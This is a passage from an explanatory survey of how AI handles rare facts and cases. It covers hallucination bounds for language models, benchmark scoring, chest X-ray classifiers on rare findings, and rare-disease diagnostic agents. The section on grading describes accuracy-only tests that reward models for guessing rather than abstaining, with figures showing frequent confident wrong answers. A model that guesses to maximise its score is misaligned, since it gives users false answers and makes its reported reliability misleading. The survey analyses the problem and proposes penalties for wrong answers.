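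Statisticians call the estimated quantity the missing mass. In Feldman's example, 17% of the training examples are singletons, so the missing mass, the share of new examples that come from unseen subpopulations, is also about 17%. A guess among ten labels is wrong 90% of the time, which makes an error of about 15% unavoidable.

### From missing facts to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applies Turing's estimate to language models. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model generates. The paper covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as where a named person ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday. It excludes facts that follow a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

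Their setting is generous to the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, and the model generates documents of its own without any question to answer. They call the model calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability turn up in real text about that often. Some share of real text, the missing mass, consists of facts that were not in the training data. A calibrated model must therefore devote about the same share of its output to statements it has never seen. It has no means of telling which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that output is false. This gives the bound

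$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \text{share of facts seen exactly once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms}$$

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as false statements outnumber true ones by more.

The underlying problem is that pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, which is a different task from stating facts. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful even when the writer wanted "salad", but a chatbot that fills in a real person's lunch the same way has made something up.

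### The singleton rate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". In its arbitrary-facts model, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independently of the answers to other questions. Birthdays are the standard example, with one right date and 364 wrong ones. The training data consist of *N* questions, each paired with either its correct answer or "I don't know".

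The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that receive an actual answer exactly once in the training data, divided by *N*. The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on these data has an error rate of

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\text{fewest wrong answers to any question}} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, it is the difference between how often the model gives an answer that it assigns a probability above 1/364 and how often real text gives such an answer. If the two rates differed, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, so pre-training tends to make δ small.

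With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion training examples and δ at zero, the model must give false birthdays in at least 19% of its responses. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum.

The theorem uses singletons, the facts seen once in training, to estimate how often a question will concern a fact the model has never seen. It does not imply that models get the singletons themselves wrong, though it is easy to misread that way. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated learner can reduce its error rate to almost exactly the singleton rate, minus a small allowance for lucky guesses. One would expect this error rate from a learner that remembers every birthday it has seen, including singletons, and picks a random date for everyone else. Real models are likely to do worse because, as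 Gu and colleagues found, a model with limited capacity may store nothing about facts that appear too rarely.

Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because people write it when they lack a fact, which has little to do with whether the model has it. A model that imitates them will learn roughly how often to decline, but not which questions to decline.

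Kalai and Vempala's claim that language models must hallucinate applies only to calibrated models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it predicts text poorly. Companies also train models further after pre-training, partly to reduce false statements, and this can make the models less well calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

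### Where the bound gives no information

National capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, so their singleton rate is about zero and the theorem does not imply that models must make errors about them. Models rarely get them wrong. The theorem is also uninformative about yes-or-no questions, because with only one wrong answer the second term is 2, or 200%.

Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, but Kalai and Vempala accept that their bound does not explain them. Most references should appear several times in the training data, because authors and publishers advertise their work on web pages, CVs and indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. If so, a database of titles would help even if engineers built it entirely from the training data.

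The original bound can also guarantee nothing when the training set is too large. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine a version that assumes true statements are rare and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This version subtracts a term that grows with the number of documents. If there are a billion unseen statements for every fact, and the bound must hold with 99% probability, the term reaches 100% at about ten million documents. Kalai and Vempala remove this term by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency, which is implausible for real facts.

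Das and Srivastava avoid that extra assumption by considering innovation, their term for the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. A model that only repeats true training statements cannot hallucinate, but one that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More data will not prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

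The refinement still assumes that nothing in the data helps to tell true unseen statements from false ones. That is reasonable for birthdays, but the theorems apply less the closer a rare fact is to a learnable pattern. A model that has learned to add will produce many correct sums that it never saw in training, and a person's home town is some guide to where she went to school.

### Testing the relationship

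Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained models on data in which they controlled the share of facts that appeared only once. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training set contained 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. The share of false statements could stay that far below the share of facts seen once because miscalibration also rose.

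They found the same direction of effect in four small neural language models trained on invented biographies. They then tried to deliberately miscalibrate models by repeating some of the training examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. But in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

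These results support the theory, though only on simple artificial data, and Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the paper for the journal. Repetition is less attractive as a remedy for rare facts. Miao and Kearns think it works by concentrating probability on statements the model already makes confidently, so that the model generates fewer uncertain ones. They warn that a model may come to favour whichever facts the engineers repeated, in which case it would make fewer false statements partly by talking about fewer things.

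### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Further training could in principle have taught the model to decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that such training often fails to do this because of how developers test models.

Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never does worse, even when *p* is 1/365. Developers who choose training methods by their scores on such tests will tend to favor methods that produce guessing.

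*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures by subtracting one or three points for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
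| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores far higher under any substantial penalty for wrong answers, but both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

A penalty can be set to make answering worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence, *t*. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is

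$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should decline. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip.)

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the main tests that developers already compete on, and stating the penalty in each question. A model could then guess when a mistake carries no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large.

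*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also describes an experiment with a simple check. The model answers each question twice and declines if its two answers disagree. Each cell gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty 1, rule unstated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
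| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every score under ordinary grading and raises every score when a wrong answer loses a point. Scores rise even when the model isn't told about the penalty, so the penalty alone changes which method looks better. Stating the penalty also raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18, presumably because the model declined more of the questions it was unsure of. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models still scored below zero without the check.

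### How far scoring has changed

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten prominent benchmarks in June 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions a reply with factual errors could still score higher than an honest refusal. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. But a model that always answered wrongly with 0% confidence would have perfect calibration, so calibration error does not measure hallucination.

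Some evaluations have since begun to distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. The 2026 paper cites a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer and so makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The website Live in the Future gives second-hand hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience, a test that also reports accuracy. The rates are 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so the 86% can't be a share of all questions. It is probably a share of those GPT-5.5 didn't get right, which would mean that it declined only about 6% of all questions.

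A company may publish such a score without training its models to improve it. The experiment with the four models shows which method a scoring rule would favour, but not how much training under that rule would change a model.

Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer is also difficult. Inventing a weight limit for a lift does far more harm than inventing a meaning for an acronym, and people rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers their question. Grading answers only as right, wrong or declined also gives no credit for a partial answer such as "some time in autumn", which may be the most useful thing a model can offer about an obscure person.

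### The person with the rare question

When a model abstains, it avoids giving a false answer but still doesn't provide the true one. Suppose 900 people each ask a model one question about a common fact, which it answers correctly 95% of the time, and another 100 each ask about a rare fact, which it answers correctly 30% of the time. If the model answers everyone, it gives 885 correct answers and 115 wrong ones. If each correct answer earns one point, each wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero, its total is 885 − 345 = 540. If it declines all the rare questions, it gives 855 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, and its score rises to 855 − 135 = 720.

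The second policy spares 70 people a false answer, which may matter a great deal if the question is about a drug dose. It also denies 30 people a correct answer, and everyone who gets no answer asked about a rare fact. The model's accuracy on questions about rare facts falls from 30% to zero.

The example also assumes that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right, which is a separate problem. If it underestimates that chance, it declines questions it could have answered, including some about facts it has encoded but has trouble recalling. The consistency check also made Gemini 3 Pro decline questions it could have answered, reducing its correct answers from 71% to 61%.

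A refusal is most useful when it leads to another attempt, such as a search for documents or a referral to someone who knows. But searching does not remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing and the test gives no credit for "I don't know", a made-up answer is still more likely to earn credit.

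## Rare findings on chest X-rays

A chatbot that declines a rare question can refer the person to an expert. For X-rays that expert is a radiologist, but software may take over part of the radiologist's work. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because learning systems would outperform them within five years. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz argued in 2019 that radiologists would still be needed because they know the many rare diseases.

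Agarwal, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested Langlotz's idea in *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail*. The idea rests on the belief that people can learn from a few examples while software needs many. A fair test requires many tasks of the same kind that differ mainly in how often they come up. Chest X-rays provide such tasks because one image can show any of dozens of abnormalities, and rarer abnormalities have fewer examples to learn from.

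### Learning from labels and learning from reports

The study compared radiologists with two programs. CheXpert, from 2019, is supervised, meaning it learned from labelled images. It was trained on 224,316 X-rays from Stanford's hospital, labelled for 12 findings, and can't assess any others. Those 12 made up less than 60% of all positive findings in the study.

CheXzero is self-supervised, so it needs no such labels. Tiu, Talius and colleagues trained it to match each of 377,110 X-rays to the report a radiologist had written about it (*Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning*, 2022). To look for a finding, a user supplies a pair of phrases, such as "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air) and "no consolidation". The program scores how well each phrase fits the image and converts the two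 scores into a probability that the finding is present.

Researchers call this "zero-shot" detection because nobody labelled any examples for the program. The reports in the training data may still have described the finding many times, so a finding without labels can be well documented.

On five findings, CheXzero did about as well as three radiologists. Tiu and colleagues also tested it on 57 findings in PadChest, a Spanish collection. They measured the AUC, the chance that an image with the finding gets a higher score than an image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. CheXzero reached 0.9 on six findings and at least 0.7 on 38, and fell below 0.7 on the other 19. The test left out the rarest findings because it included only those with more than 50 positive images. A similar later program, described in *Knowledge-enhanced Visual-Language Pre-training on Chest Radiology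 Images* (2023), reached 0.9 on 31 of 177 PadChest findings that it had not seen in training, and at least 0.7 on 111.

### Radiologists and software as findings become rarer

Agarwal and colleagues used assessments by 227 radiologists, who each read about 46 cases from a set of 324 and gave a probability for each of 79 findings. Often no definitive test exists for what an X-ray shows, so the standard was the average opinion of a panel of chest specialists. The measure was concordance. For a given finding, take two images *i* and *j* that the panel rated differently:

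$$C = \Pr[\text{reader rates } i \text{ above } j \mid \text{panel rates } i \text{ above } j]$$

A tie counts as half. Guessing therefore scores 0.5, as with the AUC, however rare the finding is.

Radiologists averaged 0.58 across the 79 findings, and CheXzero averaged 0.67. CheXpert averaged 0.72 on its own 12 findings, but below 0.54 across all 79 when the researchers counted the other 67 as guesses. They divided CheXpert's 12 findings into three groups of four by frequency. Radiologists and CheXpert did worse on rarer findings. CheXzero's performance depended less on frequency, and it did better than the radiologists in every group. Agarwal and colleagues took this as evidence against the long-tail hypothesis, at least for reading chest X-rays.

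Four findings are a small sample of the tail, and the "low" group includes anything below 2%. An earlier draft of the paper, *Comparative Advantage of Humans vs AI in the Long Tail*, divided all the findings into three groups of 26 instead. CheXzero again did better than radiologists in each group, and radiologists did only slightly better than guessing on the rarest. But the findings in that group had an average panel probability below 0.2%, or less than one expected case per finding in 324 images. For 45 of the 79 findings, the panel gave no image more than a 50% chance of showing the finding. The comparison on the rarest findings therefore mostly measures how well radiologists and CheXzero rank images that probably don't show the disease, such as whether they rank an image with a 2% probability above one with a 1% probability.

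Ties also put radiologists at a disadvantage. A radiologist who enters 0% for a finding in every image scores 0.5, the same as someone guessing, even if no image shows it. A program gives nearly every image a slightly different score, so it hardly ever ties. Agarwal and colleagues also measured the distance between each reader's probability and the panel's, and some of their conclusions changed. They regard that measure as misleading for rare diseases, because anyone who always gives a low probability does well on it. They are right, but concordance has the opposite weakness, and neither measure shows how many patients with a rare disease each reader would have caught.

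The averages also hide large differences between findings. In the draft, CheXzero's concordance ranged from 0.45, which is worse than guessing, to 0.94, while the radiologists' stayed between 0.52 and 0.72. The model's scores were only weakly correlated with the radiologists', which may be a reason to use both the model and radiologists.

### Why most alarms for a rare finding are false

Before a doctor can act on a ranking, someone has to choose a threshold above which the program raises an alarm. When a finding is rare, most of the alarms will be false, even with a good program.

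Suppose 50 images out of 10,000 show a finding. A program has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the images with the finding, and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes 95% of the images without it. It flags 45 of the 50. It also flags 5% of the other 9,950, or about 498. Of its 543 alarms, about 8% are right:

$$\frac{0.90 \times 50}{0.90 \times 50 + 0.05 \times 9{,}950} \approx 0.083$$

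If 2,000 of the images showed the finding, the same program would raise 1,800 true alarms and 400 false ones, so 82% of its alarms would be right. At the original frequency, specificity would have to rise to about 99.5% for half the alarms to be right.

Accuracy does not reflect this. The program classifies about 95% of the images correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.5% correctly and miss every patient with the disease. An 8% hit rate may still be useful. It is about 17 times the rate of the disease among all the images, so a second look at the 543 flagged images may be worth the time if the disease is dangerous and treatable.

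### More recent models and very small numbers

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on 30 findings between systems newer than CheXpert and CheXzero. The teams trained their systems on 142,928 PadChest images with labels extracted from reports, and the organisers tested the systems on 1,400 images that radiologists had checked. The competition did not compare the systems' performance with that of radiologists.

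The main measure was average precision, which takes false alarms into account. For each finding, the images are ranked from most to least suspicious. Each image that really shows the finding is given a value, which is the share of images up to and including that one that show it. The score is the average of these values. If only one image in the test shows the finding, ranking it first gives a score of 1 and ranking it 77th gives 1/77, or 0.013. The overall score is the plain average over all 30 findings. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026), from the winning team, explains that this makes a rare finding count as much as a common one.

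| Team | Normal | Common (over 10%) | Medium (1–10%) | Rare (0.1–1%) | Very rare (under 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.873 | 0.734 | 0.484 | 0.468 | 0.826 |
| 2nd | 0.870 | 0.736 | 0.489 | 0.455 | 0.328 |
| 3rd | 0.835 | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.381 |
| 4th | 0.852 | 0.690 | 0.429 | 0.359 | 0.347 |
| 5th | 0.796 | 0.661 | 0.384 | 0.368 | 0.258 |
| 6th | 0.780 | 0.568 | 0.281 | 0.157 | 0.038 |

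Dong and colleagues write that performance falls consistently as findings become rarer. The table broadly supports this, but part of the fall comes from the measure, average precision. A random ranking scores roughly the finding's frequency, so guessing scores above 0.1 on a common finding and below 0.01 on a rare one. A score of 0.468 on rare findings is therefore far above chance.

The winner's 0.826 on very rare findings doesn't fit the trend. This group contains six findings, including emphysema and hydropneumothorax (air and fluid between the lung and the chest wall). In the published scores for single findings, the winner has a perfect 1.000 on both of these, and the second team has 0.121 and 0.013. These scores suggest that the test had only one or two images of some of the six findings. If so, a single lucky ranking could move a score from near zero to one.

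Almost all of the winning team's lead in the competition comes from the six rarest findings, for which there is the least evidence. The winner scored 0.585 overall and the second team 0.483, but on the other 24 findings their averages are 0.525 and 0.521. Giving every finding equal weight keeps good results on common findings from hiding failure on rare ones, but it also lets a handful of images decide the ranking.

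The winner's average AUC was 0.926, but at the organisers' fixed threshold it detected, on average, only 30% of the images with each finding. With a lower threshold, it would have detected more of them but also produced more false alarms.

### Subgroups hidden inside a label

Even separate scores for every finding can hide a failure. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and carry different risks, and a program may do well on most of them and badly on a few. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this problem of unrecognised subgroups "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019).

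One example is pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in a widely used test set showed one. A standard program had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The program had apparently learned to detect drains.

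That is a serious failure, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while patients with drains are already being treated. Untreated cases, which include patients waiting for a first diagnosis, were scarce in the test set, but a program could help most with them.

Overall results can also hide smaller failures. A program for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 that were cervical, a less common type. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but, based on these rates, more than half of those the program missed.

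Even a common finding can be hard for a program to detect if it is subtle or poorly labelled. In a collection of X-rays of arms and legs, metal implants appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images, but the program detected them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. Worn joints appeared in 43%, but the AUC was 0.76. They are subtle, and only 60% of them had been labelled abnormal. A label for healthy images can also hide findings. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025), about an earlier round of the competition, points out that "No Finding" originally meant none of 14 listed findings. After the organisers added 12 more, some images with that label could show one of them.

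Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find hidden subgroups:

- Experts can decide in advance which subgroups matter and label them in the test images. This takes a lot of work, and nobody can label a subgroup that they haven't thought of.
- A radiologist can look through the program's mistakes for a pattern, which is how the team discovered the problem with drains. Rare but dangerous subgroups are easy to miss because they produce few mistakes to look at.
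- Software can sort the images into clusters that the program represents in similar ways, and a person can then examine the clusters with the most errors. For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 17% of a high-error cluster and 84% of a low-error one. The same method found no useful separation in the arm and leg images.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes another problem with clustering. Training tends to make a network ignore differences that should not affect the diagnosis, such as how the image was taken. If such a difference causes errors anyway, it may leave too little trace in the network's internal representation for clustering to find. Comparing results by age, sex or hospital does not solve this problem, because many causes of failure are missing from patient records.

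### Giving rare examples more weight

The simplest remedy is to make mistakes on rare examples count for more in training. Let *N* be the number of images, *K* the number of classes and *n_c* the number of images in class *c*. If ℓ_i is the loss on image *i* and *c(i)* is its class, engineers minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{c(i)}\,\ell_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad w_c = \frac{N}{K\,n_c}$$

With 50 positive images in 10,000 and two classes, a positive image gets a weight of 100 and a negative one about 0.5. The two classes then have the same total weight, and a mistake on one positive image adds as much to the loss as the same mistake on 199 negative ones. If one of the 50 positive labels is wrong, that mislabeled image also gets 199 times the weight of a negative image.

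The winning team in the 2026 competition used a gentler version, which counts each additional example of a class slightly less than the one before. It replaces *n* with an "effective number", (1 − β^n)/(1 − β), where β is slightly below 1. With β = 0.9999, the 50 positive images still count as about 50, but the 9,950 negatives count as only about 6,300, so the ratio between the weights falls from 199 to 126.

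Three of the six teams in the table used a related method called asymmetric loss, which gives less weight to images that lack a given finding and are already easy for the program to classify. Most images lack most findings, so these easy cases would otherwise dominate the training.

Oversampling has nearly the same effect as weighting. Engineers leave the loss unchanged but show the network the rare images more often. To make half of 10,000 training steps positive, they show each of the 50 positive images 100 times. They can rotate or flip the copies to vary them, but the copies still come from the same 50 patients. Oversampling is more complicated for X-rays because a patient with a rare finding often has common ones too, and repeating the image repeats them all.

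Both methods need labels and at least a few examples, and both change what the program's probabilities mean. In the weighted example, the program learns odds that are about 199 times too high, so a patient with an ordinary risk of 0.5% gets a score of 50%. As a probability, that score is a gross overestimate, even if it helps the program catch more cases. Engineers can convert the probabilities back by dividing the odds by 199. They can also train without weights and lower the alarm threshold, which may achieve much of the same benefit if the program already ranks the images well.

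The drawback is more false alarms for people without the disease. Suppose weighting raises sensitivity from 60% to 90% and lowers specificity from 99% to 95%. In the 10,000 images, the program then detects 15 more patients and raises 398 more false alarms.

Dong and colleagues conclude from the competition that reweighting and resampling are still not enough. The scores on rare findings support this, but they don't show how much the methods helped, because each team also chose its own network, image size and outside training data.

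### Protecting the worst-off group

Weighting pneumothorax cases more heavily would not fix the problem with drains, because it would raise the weight of treated and untreated patients by the same factor. A drain would still appear in 80% of those cases.

Worst-group training deals with this directly. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) names GroupDRO as its standard form. Instead of the average loss over all images, it minimises the average loss within whichever group currently has the highest:

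$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and *n_g* for the number of images in group *g*. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises that weight while the group's loss is high.

Suppose there are 1,000 pneumothorax patients and two possible programs, with these numbers of missed cases:

| | With a drain (800) | Without a drain (200) | All patients |
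|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 40 (5%) | 80 (40%) | 120 (12%) |
| Program B | 120 (15%) | 40 (20%) | 160 (16%) |

Ordinary training selects A because it makes fewer mistakes in total. Worst-group training selects B because its highest miss rate in any group is 20%, compared with 40% for A. B misses 40 more patients overall, so choosing it makes sense only if missing an untreated patient is worse than missing a treated one, which is clearly true for pneumothorax. But the worst-group formula doesn't measure which misses are more harmful, and it gives just as much weight to a group that has poor results only because its labels are wrong.

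It also needs to know which group each training image belongs to, and this information is missing when a subgroup is hidden. *Beyond Metadata* lists methods that need fewer group labels, including putting extra emphasis on examples that are hard for the network and retraining only the network's last layer. Hard examples include rare cases, but also mislabelled ones.

### When a network fits every example

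Loss weights can lose most of their effect in a large network. They matter when the network can reduce some errors only by increasing others, but many modern networks can fit practically all their training examples. If the loss on every image is close to zero, the weighted total is too, whether a positive image has a weight of 1 or 100. So is the loss on the worst group. The network may still fail on new patients with the rare finding, but the training loss no longer pushes it to improve.

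The weights do influence training before the network fits all its training examples. Engineers can therefore stop training early, or penalise large parameters, to keep the network from fitting them all. This restores the trade-off between errors, but it also limits memorisation, and Feldman calculated that limiting memorisation harms small groups more than large ones. Engineers have to test on enough rare cases to find out which effect is stronger.

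The fifth-placed team tried two methods that rely less on weights. One requires the network to classify rare findings correctly by a wider margin. The other trains the network on all the images, then retrains only its final classifier on a more balanced selection. The reasoning is that common cases can teach the network shapes and textures that also help it recognise rare ones, and a small classifier has less capacity to memorise the training images.

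Giving rare findings more weight in training cannot help when a finding has no labelled examples, because there are no examples to weight. Dong and colleagues chose six such findings for the competition's second task, and all three leading teams used models that connect images with text. The best model scored 0.617 for goitre, an enlarged thyroid gland, which appeared in about 9% of the test images. It scored 0.023 for infarction, tissue death caused by a blocked blood supply, which appeared in only three test images. A random ranking would score about 0.008 for infarction.

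## Diagnosing rare diseases

Software that reads chest X-rays checks for a fixed list of findings, but a doctor whose patient's symptoms fit nothing familiar may have to consider more than 7,000 rare diseases, each affecting fewer than one person in 2,000. Together these diseases affect over 300 million people. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a review of earlier studies, 70–80% of rare diseases have a genetic cause, and patients wait an average of four to eight years for a diagnosis.

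### Why a few hundred published cases are not enough

Suppose medical journals contain reports of 300 cases of a disease. Most doctors will never treat anyone who has it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* notes that most clinicians may see only a few patients with rare diseases in their careers. Reading the 300 reports doesn't fully make up for this lack of experience, because the patients differ from one another and share many symptoms, such as fatigue, with people who have other conditions.

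A language model's training text can include all 300 reports, but they are a tiny part of it. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on factual questions kept rising as the number of relevant documents grew from about ten to 10,000, so 300 is not many. Diagnosis may also require recalling facts in reverse, which models are often worse at. A reference work names a disease and lists its symptoms, whereas a doctor starts with the symptoms and needs to find the disease.

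### Matching coded symptoms against a database

The traditional approach relies on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 terms for symptoms and other abnormalities. A clinician or a program translates a patient's notes into these terms, so "near sighted" becomes "Myopia", code HP:0000545. Software then compares the patient's terms with those listed for each disease in a database and ranks the diseases by how well they match.

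A symptom that occurs in few diseases is more informative than one that occurs in many. One way to measure this is

$$\text{weight of a symptom} = -\ln\left(\frac{\text{diseases with the symptom}}{\text{all diseases}}\right)$$

With 10,000 diseases in the database, a symptom shared by 2,000 of them has a weight of 1.6, and one shared by only ten has a weight of 6.9. The number of patients doesn't affect these weights. A disease with one careful description gets an entry, as does one with a thousand published cases, and the two don't compete for a model's limited capacity. The method therefore suits rare diseases well.

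*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) compared Exomiser, a widely used matching program, with seven language models on 5,213 published cases of 378 genetic diseases. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases and in its top ten in 58.5%. For the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, the figures were 23.6% and 36.8%. The language models date from 2023 to 2025 and were given the coded terms in sentence form instead of a doctor's notes. Several of the researchers also helped develop Exomiser.

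Matching is much less accurate on ordinary hospital records. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, used software to extract coded terms from 4,306 records. With these terms, Exomiser ranked the right disease first in only 5.7% of cases. A language model that Yang and colleagues had trained on records from the same institutions reached 68.4% given the full text, but only 19.2% given the coded terms alone.

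Part of the problem is that automatic extraction produces many irrelevant terms. When Yang and colleagues also tried giving Exomiser only the terms that the database lists for the patient's actual disease, the share of cases with the right disease in the top five rose from 13.4% to 42.7% in records with more than four such terms. Nobody could do this for a new patient, because it requires knowing the diagnosis. In *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes*, Shyr, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a program to put the informative terms first, using features that include the weight above. Its lists were closer to clinicians' choices than an earlier program's, with a similarity of 0.70 against 0.58.

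Full records also contain clues that have no code, such as how the patient responded to a drug. A doctor may have chosen that drug because she already suspected the disease, so the comparison slightly favors language models over Exomiser.

### DeepRare: searching for each patient

DeepRare is an agent, a system in which a language model carries out a task by calling on other programs. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, describe how it works:

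1. A language model turns the patient's notes into coded terms.
2. DeepRare searches the web, medical journals and rare-disease databases for those terms. It also searches a bank of 67,795 earlier cases for the 50 most similar patients, re-ranks them, and discards any that a smaller language model finds irrelevant.
3. It runs older matching programs, including Exomiser if the patient's genetic data are available.
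4. The main language model proposes some diseases, looks up each one and checks it against the patient.
5. If the model rules out every candidate, DeepRare searches more widely and starts again. Otherwise it returns a ranked list with its reasons and links to the sources.

Given coded symptoms, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in an average of 57.2% of cases across the test collections, compared with 33.4% for the best language model working alone. DeepRare's results ranged from 78% on a set of 40 cases drawn from research papers to 29% on records from a Boston hospital.

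Much of DeepRare's accuracy comes from its tools and searches. DeepSeek-V3, the model that usually runs it, averaged 27% accuracy alone and 57% inside the system on five public collections. Adding genetic data helped about as much, raising DeepRare's accuracy from 39.9% to 69.1% for 168 patients at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. Exomiser reached 55.9% with the same information.

Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five doctors who each had at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. On 163 cases from Xinhua Hospital, DeepRare ranked the right disease first 64.4% of the time and the doctors 54.6%. The doctors could use search engines, but they had much less information than usual because they received only the coded symptoms, without access to the notes or the patient.

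Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which DeepRare's top five did not include the right disease. In 41% of them, it had given too much weight to vague signs or too little to telling ones. In another 38.5%, it had chosen a disease that looks nearly the same, such as Cornelia de Lange syndrome instead of CTCF-related disorder. Factual errors and misuse of the retrieved documents each accounted for only 2.5%. Retrieval had apparently prevented most factual errors, but DeepRare still had to weigh the evidence, and coded symptoms alone could not distinguish some similar diseases.

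### RaDaR: training on rare cases

In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead trained an existing language model further on rare diseases. Their model, RaDaR, has 32 billion parameters, few enough for a hospital to run it on its own computers. The training set contained 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones written by a model.

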